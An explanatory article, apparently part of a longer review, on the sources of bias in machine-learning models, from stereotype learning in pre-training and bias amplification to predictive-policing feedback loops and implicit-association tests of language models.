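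PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

Suppose a text of a million words contains "Italy" 1,000 times, "lazy" 2,000 times and "diligent" 500 times. "Lazy" appears within 40 words of "Italy" 32 times, and "diligent" 4 times. The PMI of "Italy" and "lazy" is log₂ [0.000032 / (0.001 × 0.002)] = log₂ 16 = 4. For "diligent" it is log₂ 8 = 3. The difference of 1 means that, after adjusting for how common each word is, "lazy" is twice as strongly associated with "Italy" as "diligent" is. If the model learned its stereotypes from such patterns, it should favour the stereotype most in the pairs where this difference is largest.

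### When OLMo 2 learned its stereotypes

Before training, the smallest OLMo 2 model, with about a billion parameters, assigned a higher probability to the stereotyping sentence in 46% of the CrowS-Pairs. This score rose to 54% after 5,000 training steps and 58% after 20,000. Yahia and colleagues define the acquisition of bias as the period when the score rises most sharply, which for this model fell within the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pre-training. The score changed little after that. The other models they followed showed the same early rise.

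By this "early" point, the model had already processed about 270 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), nearly as many as the 300 billion in Pythia's entire training run.

The link with the training text appeared in the same period. Before training, the models' preferences did not correlate with the PMI differences. From step 2,000 onwards, they correlated positively on both tests, in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, even after the researchers adjusted for word frequency and sentence length. In OLMo 2, the correlation rose sharply and then stayed fairly stable.

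The timing alone is weak evidence, because a model's general ability to predict words improves in the same period, and any two curves that rise and then level off will look related. The correlation across pairs is more persuasive because it shows that, within a single checkpoint, the model tends to favour a stereotype more when its training text associates the words more strongly.

Yahia and colleagues also examined whether post-training replaces what the model learned earlier. They disrupted the stereotype by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the group's name, such as "Italy". They then restored the original values at one point in the network at a time and measured how much of the model's preference for the stereotype returned. In three families of small models, values copied from the model before post-training restored the preference about as well as the post-trained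 model's own values, and vice versa. Post-training therefore seems to leave the association largely in place, though it changed the association's strength. For example, the preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2.

### Random seeds and data recipes

If the data produce the bias, different data should produce different amounts of it. Judging such a difference requires knowing how much the bias score varies when the data stay the same. The ten Pythia versions were trained on the same data with different random seeds, which determine arbitrary details of training such as the numbers a model starts with. The 25 other models were trained on different mixtures of data.

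| Score | Range across 10 seeds | Range across 25 data recipes |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all pairs | 48.8–52.8% | 52.0–59.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 56.9–61.3% | 55.0–66.6% |
| CrowS-Pairs, physical appearance | 45.8–65.3% | 56.9–72.2% |
| StereoSet, all pairs | 56.6–59.5% | 59.4–63.7% |

The Pythia models were smaller, so only the widths of the ranges are comparable. For gender, scores varied much more between data recipes than between seeds, which suggests that the choice of data matters. For physical appearance, they varied more between seeds. That part of the test has only 72 pairs, and the highest and lowest seeds differ by 14 pairs.

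Specific changes to the data had no consistent effect. Leaving Reddit out of a collection called Dolma moved the gender score closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the race score in opposite directions. Mixing Dolma with a second collection, DCLM, produced no steady trend either. As DCLM's share rose from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the StereoSet score went from 61.0% to 61.8%, 61.4%, 63.5% and 61.9%. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

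Yahia and colleagues tested only one seed per recipe, so chance could explain many of these differences, including the effect of removing Reddit. The recipes also all draw heavily on the web, so a developer can't avoid a stereotype that is common there by choosing one large collection over another. The weak effects therefore don't show that data are unimportant. An experiment that alters the association itself is a better test of whether data matter.

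### Swapping pronouns and removing articles

*Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced those models, reports such an experiment. The researchers took checkpoints with 7% of training left and finished training on the same text in the same order, but replaced every masculine pronoun with a feminine one. They did this for models of four sizes and, for one of them, also made the same change over the last 21% of training.

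In every case, the altered model chose the stereotyped pronoun for an occupation less often than the original did. The largest model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. The CrowS-Pairs gender score also fell, and the altered models predicted words almost as well as the originals. Since only the pronouns in the text had changed, they must have caused the difference. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though the change was crude. With no "he" left in the text, a model might partly learn to expect "she" everywhere rather than that either sex can do a job.

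In the experiment, the last 7% of training reversed a preference, so a bias that a model acquires early is not necessarily fixed. OLMo 2's scores may have stayed level because its training text remained similar.

Five years earlier, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, had traced bias to individual documents. They defined an article's contribution as the change in the bias score when it is removed:

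contribution of article p = bias with all articles − bias with all articles except p

Retraining the embedding without each article in turn would take far too long, so the researchers derived a formula that estimates how removing an article would shift each word's list of numbers. To check it, they removed batches of articles and retrained. The estimates explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the real changes. Removing batches chosen at random rarely had a detectable effect.

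They applied the method to twenty years of *New York Times* articles, using the association test that compares science and arts words with male and female words. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, less than 1% of the total, cut the effect size from 1.35 to 0.11. They measured this drop in a different type of embedding from the one they used to select the articles, so the result did not depend on one algorithm.

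Many of the articles that increased the bias were obituaries of male scientists. Another listed 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. An article that reduced the bias was about unequal pay and recognition for women in astronomy. Articles can increase the bias even if the journalists who wrote them weren't prejudiced, because an embedding trained on an accurate list of academy members reflects the academy's history, much as the census figure for nurses reflects the history of nursing.

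Part of the result comes from a weakness in the test. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. The numbers that represent a rare word depend on few articles, so removing those articles can change those numbers a lot and shift the average. Removing 0.07% of the articles could reverse the measured bias. However, some influential articles contained synonyms of the test's science or arts words but none of the words themselves. This shows that indirect links, which the LAION-400M audit did not count, can have a strong effect.

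### Swapping the fine-tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) compared how pre-training and instruction fine-tuning influence a model's cognitive biases. Instruction fine-tuning is a form of post-training in which a model learns from examples of requests and good answers. The study covered 32 biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a person's estimate. Most of these are errors of reasoning rather than unfairness towards a group, but the set included stereotyping.

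The researchers fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo and T5, on each of two sets of instructions with three different seeds, which gave twelve models. If the instructions were the main source of bias, models that shared instructions should have similar biases. If pre-training mattered more, models with the same base should have similar biases.

The base model mattered more than the instructions. On a measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is complete overlap, grouping the models by base scored 0.10. Grouping them by instructions scored 0.03, little better than random grouping at 0.01. A comparison of models built on Llama 2 and Mistral gave the same ordering.

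A score of 0.10 is still low, and the two base models differ in design as well as in training data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the data. Fine-tuning also had a larger effect than the paper's title might suggest. On one test of whether prior beliefs distort judgements about an argument's logic, OLMo's bias rose from 0.00 to 0.53 after fine-tuning, on a scale from −1 to 1. Itzhak and colleagues interpret such changes as fine-tuning bringing out a tendency already created in pre-training. That fits their results, but someone who used the model before and after fine-tuning would still see a new bias.

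### What the stereotype pairs measure

Much of the evidence on when language models acquire bias depends on the sentence-pair tests CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which have well-known faults. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reports that people who checked examples from both tests accepted 80% of those from CrowS-Pairs and 62% of those from StereoSet. Later reviewers were much harsher, and one group judged only 3% of CrowS-Pairs sound. Yahia and colleagues used a revised version, but *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) still describes considerable noise in both datasets.

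Even with better sentences, StereoSet would need control groups. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý, 2023) adds them. If a model prefers "lazy" to "diligent" in a sentence about women, this suggests gender bias only if the preference is weaker in the same sentence about men. For the gender pairs, the model tested preferred the supposedly stereotypical word in 71% of the original sentences and in 64% of those with the gender swapped. So most of its preference had little to do with gender. One reason is that the stereotypical words tend to be more common in general. The scores were consistently higher for the original groups, which suggests some real bias, but far less than the raw percentage implies.

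Pikuliak and colleagues also question why 50% should count as unbiased, since a person who endorsed a sexist sentence half the time would hardly seem fair. The OLMo 2 figures show another problem with that threshold. Before any training, the model preferred the stereotyping sentence in 57% of gender pairs and only 21% of religion pairs. An untrained model can't have learned stereotypes, so these figures must reflect something else, probably the length and spelling of the words. After 20,000 training steps, the figures were 63% and 41%. By the usual convention, the model was then biased towards stereotypes about gender and against stereotypes about religion, even though its religion score had risen by 20 points and its gender score by only 6.

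Word frequency may also explain part of the early rise, because a model probably learns which words are common before it learns much else. Frequency is less likely to explain the correlation with the training text, since Yahia and colleagues adjusted for it. The correlation is therefore better evidence than the scores that models learn stereotypes from text.

### Whether debiasing has to happen in pre-training

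Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pre-training and cannot rely on post-training. Their results support only the narrower claim that the usual kinds of post-training leave these sentence preferences mostly unchanged. Post-training designed to remove stereotypes might do better. *Pythia* cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning on balanced data reduced gender bias "with some success", and its own experiment shows that changing the data late in training can have a large effect. None of the 25 data recipes offered a reliable way to debias a model from the start.

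The models were also small. The largest had 13 billion parameters, and the experiments on data recipes and internal representations used models with one or two billion. Larger models may respond differently, as the effect in the pronoun experiment grew with model size.

The more serious problem is that the probability a model assigns to a sentence may not match how the model behaves in use. Yahia and colleagues tried a question-answering test, but early checkpoints often gave no valid answer. Two of the OLMo 2 models strongly preferred particular answer letters even after post-training, which could make their bias scores look close to zero regardless of the stereotypes they had learned.

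*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary use, in which a newer model, OLMo 3, writes stories about people in different occupations and researchers record the characters' gender. The paper compares the model after pre-training with the versions saved after each of three post-training stages. OLMo 3's developers also released its instruction data, which link most of the 15 occupations examined mainly with men, so researchers can check whether the characters' gender follows the same pattern.

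## Separating pre-existing bias from bias added by algorithms and use

The pronoun experiment with Pythia changed the training text and kept the algorithm the same. Researchers can also keep the data fixed and change the type of model, the settings it runs with, or the environment it operates in. If the bias changes, the data alone did not produce it.

The hiring example contained a small test of this sort, in which the files and the trained model stayed the same and only the decision rule changed. Using a cut-off closed the gap between groups A and B, while filling places from the top of the ranking excluded group B.

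A bias that stays the same under every algorithm probably comes from the data, but the algorithms may also share a flaw. For instance, most are designed to maximize accuracy, which can exaggerate a pattern in the data.

### How accuracy can amplify a bias

Bias amplification means that a model shows a stronger group association than its training data contain. Suppose 66 of 100 training photographs of people cooking show women and 34 show men, and a model has to label the cooks in 100 new photographs with the same mix. In half of them the cook is clearly visible, and the model correctly labels 33 women and 17 men. In the other half the cook is blurred or facing away. If the model labels all 50 of those cooks as women, because most cooks in its training data were, it labels 83 women in total:

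amplification = share in the output − share in the data = 0.83 − 0.66 = 0.17

Labelling every unclear cook a woman is a sensible way to get a high score, because it is right 66% of the time. Labelling a random 66% of them women would preserve the original proportions but be right only 0.66² + 0.34² = 55% of the time.

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that a model trained to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it amplified the gender imbalance in its training data. Women were 66% of the cooks in the training images and 84% in the model's output. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5 percentage points, although fewer than half of the activities showed any. The researchers then kept the same data and trained model and changed only the last step, in which the system turns scores into labels. They required the proportions of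 men and women in the output to stay close to those in the training data. This cut the amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy, so the last step had caused much of the amplification.

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of students' work, defines amplification as the gap between groups in the model's output minus the gap in the data. If human graders gave high marks to 50% of fluent English speakers and 40% of English learners, and the model gave them to 55% and 35%, the amplification would be 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. The paper predicts amplification when English learners are scarce in the training data, because the model's errors then raise fluent speakers' scores and lower learners' scores.

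Later experiments varied the model while keeping the data the same. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained image generators on handwritten sixes and nines in fixed proportions, such as 80 to 20. A network with two processing blocks roughly reproduced the training proportions, while networks with three to six blocks exaggerated them. Widening the two-block network made little difference, which suggests that depth matters more than the number of parameters.

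The amount of training data also affects bias amplification. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), amplification in an image classifier rose as the training set shrank, then fell when the set became very small.

Theory gives no simple rule for how training time affects bias either. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, show that a model can come close to a solution that captures only the majority's traits, and they calculate a minimum amount of further training needed to learn the minority's traits. According to *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), longer training increases amplification in large models but pushes bias below the level in the data in small ones. The two theories concern different quantities, so both can be right, but developers have to measure a model's bias to know whether the model amplifies it.

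### Requests that differ from the training captions

Measuring amplification requires a fair comparison between the output and the data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of people in 62 occupations with training images whose captions named the same occupations. They measured how much further the generated images were from an even split:

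amplification = |% women generated − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 points below an even split, so the amplification for engineers was 15 points. The average over all occupations was 12.57 points.

But the requests did not mention gender, while more than half of the captions did. Caption writers also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. For mechanics, 68% of the captions for women gave the person's gender, compared with 30% of those for men. If 200 of 1,000 mechanics in the data were women, the captions that don't mention gender would cover 64 women and 560 men, so women would be only 10% of that group. A model that accurately learned from those captions what a "mechanic" looks like would appear to have halved women's share, from 20% to 10%. The actual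 data for engineers shows the same pattern. Women appeared in 10% of the training images whose captions did not mention gender, the same share as in the output.

| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All those with the occupation in the caption | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the requests | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that don't mention gender | 4.35 |

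When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates amplification because some captions stated the gender, so the model only had to follow them. For captions that did not state it, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still much smaller than the first comparison suggested.

The rest of the apparent amplification comes from a mismatch between how people caption photographs and how they request them. This is closer to emergent bias than to a fault in the algorithm. The distinction makes no difference to users, because when they request engineers, nine out of ten are still men.

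### Sampling settings

A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Whoever runs the finished model chooses the number of steps and the guidance scale, w, which controls how strongly the picture follows the request:

guided prediction = prediction with the request + w × (prediction with the request − prediction without it)

A high w pushes the picture towards whatever distinguishes pictures of lawyers from pictures in general. If most lawyers in the data are men, that can include looking male.

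In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) varied these settings without retraining the model. In the faces it was trained on, nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. With low guidance and few steps, this bias was weaker in the model's output than in its training data, and with high guidance it was stronger.

They also asked Stable Diffusion for "A portrait photo of a lawyer", using between 6 and 250 steps. As the number of steps increased, men's share of the portraits rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women went from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. The bias kept growing well after image quality had stopped improving.

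Roos and colleagues suggest that taking only a few steps causes numerical errors, which divert some pictures from the most common path. If so, the setting with many steps is closest to what the model learned, and the lower figure is partly a result of those errors. Either way, an audit that leaves out the settings is hard to interpret. Still, no number of steps brought women above about 5% of lawyers, so the settings adjusted a strong association already in the trained model.

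### Stereotypes about invented groups

A bias against an invented group cannot have come from society's treatment of that group. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, used this idea to test language models with a hiring game from psychology. The player fills 40 jobs in a fictional city. For each job, the player chooses among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and learns at once whether the person hired did well. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

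The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. The researchers measured segregation with an index that rises as each group's hires become concentrated in fewer classes. It subtracts the average entropy, a measure of how evenly a group's hires are spread, from its maximum of 2:

index = 2 − average over groups of (−Σ p log₂ p)

Here p is the share of a group's hires in each class. The index is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four classes, 1 if each group is split equally between two classes, and 2 if each group is confined to a single class.

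| Player | Segregation index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning in writing first | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice scores above 0 because a group with about ten hires will rarely be spread perfectly evenly.

The likely cause is too little exploration. The first Tufa doctor will probably succeed, so the player hires another Tufa and never learns that a Weki would have done as well. Every strategy earns 36 points on average, so segregating the groups doesn't lower the player's expected score. When Wu and colleagues cut the chance of success to 10%, early hires usually failed, and the models generally tried other groups and segregated less. A bonus for hiring a group that had rarely held that class of job brought nearly all the models below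 the random level of segregation, and worked better than asking them to be fair.

A model might still have linked an invented name with a kind of job from the start. To check, the researchers gave most of the models single vacancies with no history and pooled 400 choices per model. All of them scored below the random level of 0.25. That threshold is lenient because chance produces less unevenness in larger samples, and would produce an index of only about 0.02 with 400 hires shared equally among the groups. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 when answering directly, so it may have had some initial preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.04 but still segregated the groups more than people did. The researchers did not run this check on o3, but the jobs it gave each group varied between games about as much as people's choices did, which would be unlikely if it had begun with fixed stereotypes.

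The particular stereotypes were therefore mostly new, but the models may have learned the habit of judging groups on a few cases from human writing, since people in the experiment did the same. The experiment cannot show whether they did, because it did not vary the training data. Newer and larger models segregated more than their predecessors. When both answered directly, Claude Sonnet 4 scored over eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku.

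### Feedback in predictive policing

Early luck can affect police patrols in the same way, although a police department usually starts with years of unequal records. Predictive policing can combine pre-existing, technical and emergent biases, and simulations make it possible to separate them.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police, to drug arrest records from Oakland, California. Police there had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, although estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. The algorithm would have sent extra patrols to Black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents' neighbourhoods, even though the two groups used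 drugs about equally often. This first simulation had no feedback, so the disparity came from the old records and the decision to forecast from them.

They then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The forecasts became steadily more concentrated on the same places. The difference between the two simulations is the effect of feedback.

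The estimates of drug crime assume that people commit drug crimes where they live, a weakness Lum acknowledges in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crimes. A company representative told Mic that this was because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) also pointed out that the study did not use predictions PredPol had made for any police force. The simulations are therefore evidence of how such software can behave, but they don't show what it did in a particular city.

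A smaller example shows how the rules for patrols and records affect the result. Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal crime, but past policing has left 60 arrests on record in North and 40 in South. The police have 100 patrols per round, and each patrol makes one arrest in either district.

If the police divide patrols in proportion to recorded arrests, they send 60 to North and 40 to South. The records grow to 120 and 80, then to 180 and 120. The old bias never shrinks, and each new round of records seems to confirm it. If the police instead send every patrol to the district with more arrests, the records become 160 and 40, then 260 and 40, then 360 and 40.

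| North's share of recorded arrests | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols in proportion to arrests | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| All patrols to the district with more arrests | 60% | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| Patrols in proportion, with some arrests left out of the data | 60% | 57% | 55% | 54% |

The last row uses a correction from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017). The more often police patrol a district, the more of its arrests they leave out of the data. In the first round, North gets 60% of the patrols, so the police leave out 60% of its new arrests and record 24. They leave out 40% of South's and also record 24. The two districts, which have equal crime, now add equal numbers to the records, and the old gap slowly loses its influence. Since the starting records and the true crime rates are the same in every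 row, the differences between the rows come entirely from the rules.

Ensign and colleagues modelled the proportional rule as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. The colour of the ball drawn decides which district to patrol, and finding a crime there adds another ball of that colour. If crime rates are equal, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and luck. If each district also starts with a single arrest, every split is equally likely, so the rule can produce a large disparity from equal records, as in the hiring game.

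The result is more extreme when the rates are unequal. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in North and an 11% chance in South, all the patrols eventually go to South, but this can take a very long time. If the districts start with equal records, large enough for luck to average out, North's record would have to grow to more than three billion times its starting size before South received 90% of the patrols.

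The process is faster when rates differ more and the software discards old records. In a simulation of two Oakland districts over 1,000 days, with 1% of records disappearing each day, practically all patrols ended up in one district, though its estimated drug use justified only 56.7%. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it. With the correction, patrols settled near the right share.

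The correction assumes that an officer is equally likely to record a given offence in either district. If officers arrest people in North for conduct they ignore in South, the software will learn that difference even without a feedback loop. Removing the emergent bias would then leave the pre-existing bias in place.

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in spring 2020, and Oakland's city council banned predictive policing in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

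### Whether bias is mainly a data problem

In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that developers blame data too readily and overlook their own design choices. For example, accuracy for groups with few examples can depend on how long a model is trained and whether developers use differential privacy, a technique that limits how much anyone can learn from a model about any one person in its data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites work by Hooker and colleagues, who found that compressing a trained model can reduce its accuracy for minorities.

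Hooker also doubts that developers can repair data well enough. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, Hooker argues that a repair requires them to know in advance which sensitive attributes will cause harm and to have complete, reliable labels for those attributes. They rarely have either, and proxies can defeat the repair even when developers have both.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) likewise concludes that cleaner data would probably not be enough, partly because studies typically find stronger biases in models than in their training data. This evidence calls for caution because, as the work on image captions shows, a poor comparison can create most of such a difference. The paper's other example is more convincing. Language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people, and they are unlikely to have learned this preference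 from human writing.

There is also strong evidence that data influences bias. The proportions of women and men in captioned images predicted 60–70% of the variation in gender bias between words, and swapping pronouns in the data late in training reversed a model's preference. These findings do not refute Hooker, whose examples mostly concern accuracy for small groups rather than associations such as the one between "lawyer" and men.

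Asking what percentage of a bias comes from data is often meaningless. In the cooking example, the algorithm added 17 points to women's share. It would have added nothing if the training photographs had shown equal numbers of men and women, because there would have been no majority to favour, or if every cook had been clearly visible. The increase depended on both the imbalance and the guessing rule, so a developer could remove it by changing either one. For well-known stereotypes, the data seem to determine which group a model associates with what, while the algorithm and settings affect how strongly. Hooker's argument is most important where a system learns from its own decisions, because even balanced data can then become unbalanced.

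### A procedure for attributing a bias

The right remedy depends on the source. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends collecting data from more groups when some are missing, for example, but detecting loops and bringing in outside data when a system feeds on its own output. A researcher who finds a bias in a model can look for its source as follows:

1. Compare the output with training examples that resemble the requests. If the model matches those examples but not the data as a whole, the extra bias comes from how people use it.
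2. Run the same trained model with different wording, settings and cut-offs, and record how far the bias moves.
3. Retrain on the same data with several random seeds to see how much the result varies by chance. Then change the model's design or training objective. A change larger than the variation between seeds points to technical bias.
4. Keep the algorithm, alter the suspected pattern in the data and retrain. If the bias follows the alteration, the model learned it from the data.
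5. Compare the data with an independent record, such as a census or a health survey, and find out how the developers collected and filtered them. This helps to distinguish a pattern in society from one that the developers introduced. Whether a pattern in society is unfair remains a moral question.
6. Simulate repeated use with and without feedback, and include invented groups. A disparity that grows only with feedback is emergent.

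Outsiders can test how a commercial model responds to different wording, repeated use and sometimes different settings, but they usually cannot retrain it or inspect its data. They can therefore show that use or settings add to a bias, but can rarely prove that the rest came from society.

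## Controlled tests of finished language models

Researchers who cannot retrain a commercial model or read its training data can still control what they send it. They can change a name, a dialect, an accent or a word for a group, keep everything else the same and compare the answers. This method comes from social science. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, any consistent difference in employers' replies had to come from the applicant's name.

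Suppose a model reads 1,000 résumés twice, first with the name "Emily" at the top and then with "Lakisha". It recommends 620 with the name Emily and 590 with Lakisha. Of these, 50 are recommended only as Emily and 20 only as Lakisha. The model's answers are partly random, so some résumés would get different answers even if the name made no difference, but those should split about evenly between the two names. A split as uneven as 50 to 20 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

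This shows that the model treats the two names differently. The difference is also unfair in Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms, since a first name is no better a reason to reject someone than the surname in their credit example. The result does not show that race alone is responsible, because a name can also suggest a person's age or social class. The model could have learned the difference from web text in pre-training or from the people who rated its answers in post-training, and the result does not show which, because either would produce the same 30 missing recommendations.

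DW reports that an Indian job applicant asked ChatGPT to proofread the English in his application, and ChatGPT also replaced his surname with one that signals a higher caste. A single case can't establish a pattern, but a researcher could look for one by submitting the same application under surnames from several castes.

### Stereotypes in models that pass explicit tests

Developers train models not to express prejudice, so asking a model directly often reveals little. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave OpenAI's GPT-4 standard tests of explicit bias. One set of questions leaves out the facts needed to answer, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, had not worked hard enough to keep their job. In 98% of cases, GPT-4 correctly replied that it lacked the information. Its answers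 to 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions also varied little with the social group of the person involved.

The researchers then turned the Implicit Association Test into a written request. They gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half about home and weddings and half about offices. The model had to write one of the names next to each word. The score is:

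bias = share of Julia's words that are about home + share of Ben's words that are about work − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no stereotype. GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it assigned to "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were in science and mathematics, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When it sorted 16 emotional words between "black" and "white", it assigned all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant ones to "white", which gives the maximum score of 1.

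Bai and colleagues ran such tests on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. None of the models refused the task. On average they produced stereotypical pairings, and the larger models tended to score higher.

The colour words themselves may explain part of the result for race. English uses "black" and "dark" negatively in phrases unrelated to race, such as "black mood" and "dark days", and a model's training text will contain many of them. The models showed less bias when the researchers used African and Arab names instead of colour words, and none on average for Asian and Hispanic names.

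To see whether the associations affected decisions, the researchers had each model write short profiles of two people and then divide two roles between them. GPT-4 was more likely to give Julia the workshop on weddings and Ben the one on management. It also tended to recommend candidates with white names for executive jobs and candidates with Black names for secretarial jobs. Across the eight models, decisions went against the disadvantaged group more than half the time, though the pattern was weaker than in the word lists. Contrary to this pattern, the models favoured gay candidates. The models refused about a fifth of the requests.

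In GPT-4, each one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. This link is less impressive than it looks because the researchers designed the two tasks to match and put both into one request, so the word list could have influenced the decision that followed it. They acknowledge that the matching may limit how far the result applies to ordinary use.

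The bias also shrank, but did not vanish, when GPT-4 gave yes-or-no answers about one person at a time. It answered yes to giving an unfavourable role to someone from the advantaged group 59% of the time, against 85% for someone from the disadvantaged group. For favourable roles, the figures were 93% and 97%. Bai and colleagues suggest that post-training could cause the larger bias in comparisons, because it often uses people's choices between two answers. A simpler possibility is that a forced choice has no neutral answer, so even a slight preference decides it.

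### Extra reasoning for unexpected pairings

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the length of that text can serve the same purpose as reaction times in the human association test. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, measured this length in tokens. They told a model to always put men under "career" and women under "family", then asked where "Steve" belonged. In the other condition, they reversed the rule. In their illustration, a model uses 64 tokens to put Steve under "career" and 192 to put him under "family".

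The study included ten such tests on five models. OpenAI's o3-mini used an average of 53% more tokens when the rule contradicted the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B also used more tokens on most tests, though DeepSeek-R1's differences were smaller.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite on all six tests of race and gender, writing more when the rule matched the stereotype. It behaved like the other models on the tests of flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, and young and old people. Among the other models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b showed no significant difference on one of the three race tests. Only Qwen-3 clearly showed the expected pattern on a test of whether mental illness seems more temporary than physical illness.

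Lee and Lai attribute Claude's reversal to its safety training. Its reasoning texts often discussed bias, and 16% of them mentioned the association test by name. But they did so mostly when the rule contradicted the stereotype, the condition in which Claude wrote less, so the explanation is incomplete.

The models also refused different requests, nearly all of them in the race tests:

| Model | Refusals | Share of refusals where the rule contradicted the stereotype |
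|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 761 | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2,756 | 16% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,418 | 46% |

Each race test required the model to put one group under "unpleasant". Claude mostly refused when that group was Black Americans, while o3-mini mostly refused when it was white Americans. Lee and Lai find o3-mini's pattern particularly concerning. Anthropic and OpenAI had both trained their models to avoid offensive content, so post-training doesn't shift every model's responses in the same direction.

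The extra tokens suggest that one rule is harder for the model to apply. They are not unfair treatment in themselves, because the model puts Steve in the requested category either way. Extra tokens also appeared with insects and flowers, so the effect probably comes from learned associations in general, of which social stereotypes are one kind.

### Whether reasoning reduces the bias

A model that reasons before answering might notice a stereotype and correct it. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-list test with and without reasoning. They used 15 stereotypes that had shown a consistent bias in the original study and ran each test 50 times.

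| Models | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the best evidence that reasoning can help, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they had to compare two models that differ in more than reasoning. Llama had no reasoning switch, so they told it to think step by step.

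Apsel and Jones then tried words with no social content. "Cause" is neutral, but people write about causing damage more often than causing joy, while "restore" tends to appear with pleasant words. The models picked up these associations, and reasoning did not significantly reduce them in any model, so it doesn't seem to weaken everything a model has learned from which words appear together. They think reasoning may bring in values from training that specifically concern social stereotypes. This would also explain why the improvement was largest for the well-known stereotype linking Black people with guilt and close to zero for skin tone, where the words "dark" and "light" have many innocent uses.

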